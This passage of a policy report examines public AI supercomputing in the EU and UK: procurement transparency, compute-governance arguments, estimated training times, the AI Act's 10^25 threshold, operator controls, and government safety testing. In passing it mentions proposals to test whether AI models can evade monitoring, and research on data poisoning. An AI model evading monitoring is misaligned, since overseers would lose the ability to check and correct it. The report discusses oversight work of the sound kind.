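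| Terms | Procurement notice for Isambard-AI, model contract for some EuroHPC machines | Published tender conditions, with no signed contracts yet | "Market terms", with no published agreement |
| Results | Some figures on projects and use | Yearly data for the JU's board, with no duty in Article 12b to publish it | Monthly reports to BTI's board |

The JU's financial rules also require it to publish a yearly list of its contracts and grants. The EuroHPC JU's *Publications* page has the 2025 list and that year's final accounts. The gigafactory contracts should therefore appear in a later list, though it may not include the price per chip-hour.

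The differences partly reflect the law. Public bodies have to advertise large purchases so that suppliers can compete, but they usually negotiate share purchases privately. The British government has withheld information about some of the fund's investments, values and terms as commercially sensitive.

There are good reasons for some secrecy. If a start-up knew the highest price the fund would pay, it could hold out for that price. If a company's finances were disclosed, rivals could learn how much money it has left, and a promising firm might turn down public money to avoid this. A consortium that gives the EU a large discount in an off-take contract also won't want its other customers to know.

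But most of these reasons weaken once the deal is done. The American government's purchase of Intel shares shows that a state can disclose the number of shares, the price and its main rights, although Intel, as a listed company, already has to reveal a lot. Spain published the price of its Openchip investment to the cent, but not the size of its stake. Without both figures, taxpayers can't tell whether the state paid a fair price.

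The NAO can read confidential papers, so auditors can check a price that ministers keep from competitors. A year after each investment, the fund could also publish the cost, the size of its stake and any special rights. By then the negotiations would be over, but MPs could still question the people who made the deal.

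## Can public computing capacity be used to oversee AI development?

Public computing capacity can be used to oversee AI development only to a limited extent. A government can check users and stop jobs on a machine it owns, and a large customer can negotiate similar rights. But the main public AI machines in the EU and the UK have only about 0.2% of the world's AI computing capacity, and the leading developers don't need them. These machines are more useful for safety research and model testing than for controlling who trains AI models.

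### The argument for overseeing AI through chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the fullest early case for compute governance. AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power. Data, algorithms and finished models are hard to control because anyone can copy them at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects, and a large model requires thousands of them.

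Chips have four properties that help a regulator. Large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Owners can deny others access to their chips, and computing power is easy to measure. A handful of companies also dominate the supply chain, so a government has few suppliers to deal with.

Sastry and colleagues think governments could use these properties to find out who is developing advanced AI, direct computing time towards beneficial work, and enforce rules. Their examples include an international register of chips and compulsory reports from cloud companies. More speculatively, they suggest that manufacturers could limit how many chips anyone can connect, or that several parties might have to agree before a risky training run could start.

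A government that buys a supercomputer mostly directs who gets computing time. It can learn about users and enforce rules on them only when they use the machine it pays for.

Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these measures are desirable. They warn that such measures could threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power, and they recommend exempting small-scale computing. They also list progress in algorithms as a threat to the whole approach.

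### What has changed since 2024

That last threat has turned out to be serious. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance records. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had used 10^26 operations as the threshold for deciding which models needed controls. A regulator relying on that threshold would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

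Kaplan's explanation is rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Developers have also changed how they use their chips. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that when the EU drafted its AI Act, 90–99% of the computing power used in training went to pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Developers now rely much more on later stages such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. They also use distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output and can end up more capable than the computing power used in its own training suggests.

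The later stages of training can matter a good deal. According to Anthropic data reported by Radar Digital, three versions of the company's Claude Sonnet model (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index.

However, Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and the word "most" in "most models" allows for exceptions. In the forum discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that newer methods would reduce this to about 10^26. The guess comes from an outsider but is consistent with Kaplan's statement.

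Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements in algorithms also work best at large scale. In his hypothetical example, a technique multiplies the efficiency of a small training run by 1.1 and that of a run 100,000 times larger by four. The developers with the most chips would then gain the most from the same technique.

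Chips still limit who can compete at the frontier, but the number of operations used to train a model has become a worse guide to what it can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended that regulators update their thresholds and combine them with other measures. Anthropic now proposes testing what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building its successors, none of which a data centre's owner can learn by counting chips.

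### Could a public machine train a leading model?

Better algorithms generally make compute governance harder, but they also make public machines more relevant to it. If training a strong model takes fewer operations, more public machines are large enough to do it.

The time needed is roughly

time in seconds = operations ÷ (H100-equivalents × 10^15 × 0.4)

An H100 can do about 10^15 16-bit operations per second. The 0.4 assumes that training uses 40% of that speed, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. For JUPITER:

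10^26 ÷ (24,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 10.4 million seconds ≈ 4 months

| Capacity | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^25 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,400 | 54 days | 18 months |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 12 days | 4 months |
| 34% of a large gigafactory after expansion | 34,000 | 9 days | 3 months |
| All of a large gigafactory after expansion | 100,000 | 3 days | 1 month |

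Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which took 31 million H100 hours to train, provides a check on these assumptions. At 40% of full speed, those hours would amount to 4.5 × 10^25 operations. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25, so the training times in the table may be slightly too short. However, training with 8-bit numbers could cut them by almost half.

JUPITER could therefore have trained most of Anthropic's 2026 models in under four months each. But its users would have needed Anthropic's methods and data, as well as the whole machine, which normally serves many projects at once.

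The 34% row assumes that the EU and its member states pay the maximum and get computing time in proportion to the cost of the hardware. At the hypothetical €2 per chip-hour used earlier, they would get a third as much computing time, and 10^26 operations would take more than eight months.

Ordinary awards are far too small for a run like this. Reaching even 10^25 operations takes about 7 million H100 hours, while the largest EuroHPC award for companies is 2.4 million GPU hours and Sovereign AI's maximum is 1 million.

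The open frontier models that the EU may support with free computing time are the most likely exception. If developers publish a model's files, nobody can recall the copies, so any safety test has to come before release.

### The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, so Kaplan's statement doesn't mean that most Claude models fall below the European threshold.

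The EU amended the Act in 2026, mainly to deal with missing technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Neither reason concerns the threshold, so it was probably still 10^25 in December 2026, although the Commission can also change it without a new law.

The threshold of 10^25 operations once covered a few models, but Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models would exceed it by the end of 2028. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before its enforcement powers began. If staffing stayed at that level, there would be about three to nine models per person.

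These duties apply to the developer of a model. If a company trained a very large model on JUPITER, it would have to notify the Commission, but the EuroHPC JU would not have to do so just because it owns the chips. A separate report from the machine's operator would let the Commission check what developers tell it.

### What an owner or large customer could require

Every supercomputing centre knows who holds its user accounts. A stricter identity check would also establish who owns the user's company and who will receive the finished model. This is hardest when a cloud company rents part of the machine and resells access, because the operator may know only the cloud company's identity.

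The operator of a public computing facility could alert the regulator to a large training run before it starts. The scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, records how many chips each job uses and for how long. If a developer asks for 10,000 H100s for 30 days, the operator can estimate that the job will take 7.2 million chip-hours, or just over 10^25 operations at 40% of full speed.

A developer could avoid such a report by splitting the work into smaller jobs. The operator can add up each organisation's use over several months to address this, but it won't see what the developer does on other machines. Chip-hours also don't show whether a job is training a model or running one.

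A new model can't be safety-tested before it is trained, so the developer could instead test its previous model or a smaller version and submit a plan for the new one. The computer's owner could then release computing time in stages and require tests of the partly trained model before each new stage.

**Stopping a job** is technically the easiest measure, since the scheduler can end one within seconds. Training programs regularly save their progress, so a pause loses little work. UKRI and the business department can already pause some AIRR projects for urgent national needs, and adding safety as a reason would be a small change. But a developer that has downloaded its half-trained model can continue training it elsewhere.

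An owner can write these rules into the terms of use for the whole machine, while a customer controls only the time it buys, unless its contract gives it more. The JU's Governing Board could therefore require safety tests for the EU's share of a gigafactory without the consortium's agreement, but it would need that agreement to impose them on commercial customers.

### What the programmes require now

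The gigafactory call has the strictest identity checks, because its screening of end users extends to the customers of cloud companies. The screening is meant to protect the EU's security and strategic interests, so it could cover a hostile government's AI project but might not cover a careless European one. The EuroHPC JU will assess the screening plans when it scores the bids, not as a condition of eligibility, so a bidder with a weak plan might only lose some points.

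The call also requires each gigafactory project to comply with the AI Act. Finished AI services for public buyers must include guardrails, meant to prevent harmful output, and tools for checking legal compliance.

However, the call's minimum requirements concern sovereignty, energy and computing performance. They don't require large training runs to be reported or models to be tested for dangerous capabilities, and neither does Article 12b of the regulation. The hosting agreements could add both requirements on the grounds of protecting the EU's security.

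The general conditions for using the existing machines, such as EuroHPC's requirement for a final report and the AIRR's subsidy limits, are mostly about the proper use of public money. None deals specifically with what a finished model could do, and a final report comes too late to prevent anything. A host or an individual call can set further rules.

That is reasonable for small projects. An award of 10,000 GPU hours provides about 0.14% of the operations needed to reach the AI Act's threshold, and a formal safety review would take longer than some of the projects. It is less reasonable for a gigafactory, where a customer using the whole machine could pass the threshold in three days.

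### Would developers simply go elsewhere?

Leading AI developers would not have to move to avoid oversight through public computing capacity in the EU and the UK, because that capacity is a very small share of the world total. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world total, which implies that the world had about 20 million. The six main public machines then in use in the EU and the UK had roughly 41,000 combined, or 0.2%.

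This share could grow, but it will remain small. Suppose all seven gigafactories reach their minimum size after expansion, public buyers get 34% of the computing time, and the UK meets its target for the AIRR. Public users would then have about 340,000 H100-equivalents, including the existing EuroHPC machines. That is less than 2% of the world total in 2025, and the world total will be much larger by the time this capacity is built.

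Pilz and colleagues' dataset gives a higher figure, with about a fifth of AI supercomputer performance in 2025 belonging to owners outside industry. But the dataset covers the whole world, and it probably overstates the public share because governments publish more about their machines than companies do.

Private computing capacity is also growing faster than governments can buy their own. The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025, and a new rule for JUPITER's users would affect almost none of that capacity.

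Start-ups are easier to influence. A company that gets a million free GPU hours would probably accept a reporting duty, because it would otherwise have to pay millions for the same computing time. But these companies are among the least likely to train a dangerous model, so safety conditions on free computing time would mostly apply to the developers who need the least supervision.

A gigafactory's commercial customers fall somewhere in between. A big cloud company could do its largest training runs in the United States and use the gigafactory only to serve its own customers. The consortium needs that company's money, so it has little reason to impose conditions that other data centres don't.

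Laws that regulate models avoid most of this problem. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can do this wherever the company has its headquarters, and it can fine a company just for refusing to provide information. A developer that trains its model in Texas would still have to comply or give up the European market.

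Outside inspectors could also learn far more inside an AI company than at a public computing centre. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their computing power among uses. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and check such figures. For now, this access depends on the company's cooperation, whereas the Commission can demand information by law.

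### Safety research and government testing

Public machines can help with oversight without being among the world's largest, because much safety research uses small models or open models that anyone can download. For example, researchers can study data poisoning on Isambard-AI without training a model as large as Claude.

A project that used 100 chips for two weeks would need 33,600 GPU hours, or 0.07% of what Isambard-AI can provide in a year. Even a modest public machine could therefore support hundreds of such projects.

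Having its own computers also gives a government more freedom to test AI models. The AI Security Institute can run an open model on the AIRR, remove its safeguards with further training, and see what a malicious user could do with it. The developer can't watch the test or cut off access halfway through.

The most advanced American models are harder to test on public computers than open models, because their developers don't publish the weights, the files needed to run them. Testers normally use these models through the company's own servers. To run one on Isambard-AI, they would need the company to hand over the weights, its most valuable asset, and the company would want very good security first. Testers can still use public computers to prepare by developing their methods on open models.

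The UK guarantees the AI Security Institute capacity on the AIRR, but Article 12b doesn't reserve any gigafactory time for the EU's own evaluators. Reserving a few per cent for testing would cost little and wouldn't require anyone else's consent. Until the first gigafactories open, evaluators could apply for time on the existing EuroHPC machines.

### Does public money speed up the race?

Governments that pay for AI computing may add to the competition they want to oversee. In the preamble to its gigafactory regulation, the Council of the European Union predicts that regions able to develop and use frontier models at scale "will lead in global innovation". If every government believes this, each has a reason to build because the others are building, and less reason to slow down when a model looks dangerous.

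Public computing probably has little direct effect on the pace of AI development. Public users in the EU and the UK have very little of the world's capacity, and when chips are scarce, some of the chips they buy would otherwise have gone to private companies. Most of their projects are in areas like medicine and climate science, and don't try to build a more powerful general-purpose model.

An open frontier model from a European project could have a larger effect than the project's share of chips suggests. If the project published a new training method along with the model, developers everywhere could use the method, including those with a hundred times as many chips. Publication would also let outside researchers examine the model closely, which they can't do with most leading American systems. The EU could keep part of that benefit at lower risk by having safety researchers test the model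 before its release.

Public spending may also make governments reluctant to restrict training, because a state that has committed hundreds of millions of euros to a gigafactory won't want it to stand idle. A limit on the largest training runs wouldn't idle the chips, which could still run existing models and do scientific work. But a consortium that had promised most of its machine to a single developer might have trouble repaying its loans under such a limit. If it planned for the limit from the start, it could find other customers for the computing time.
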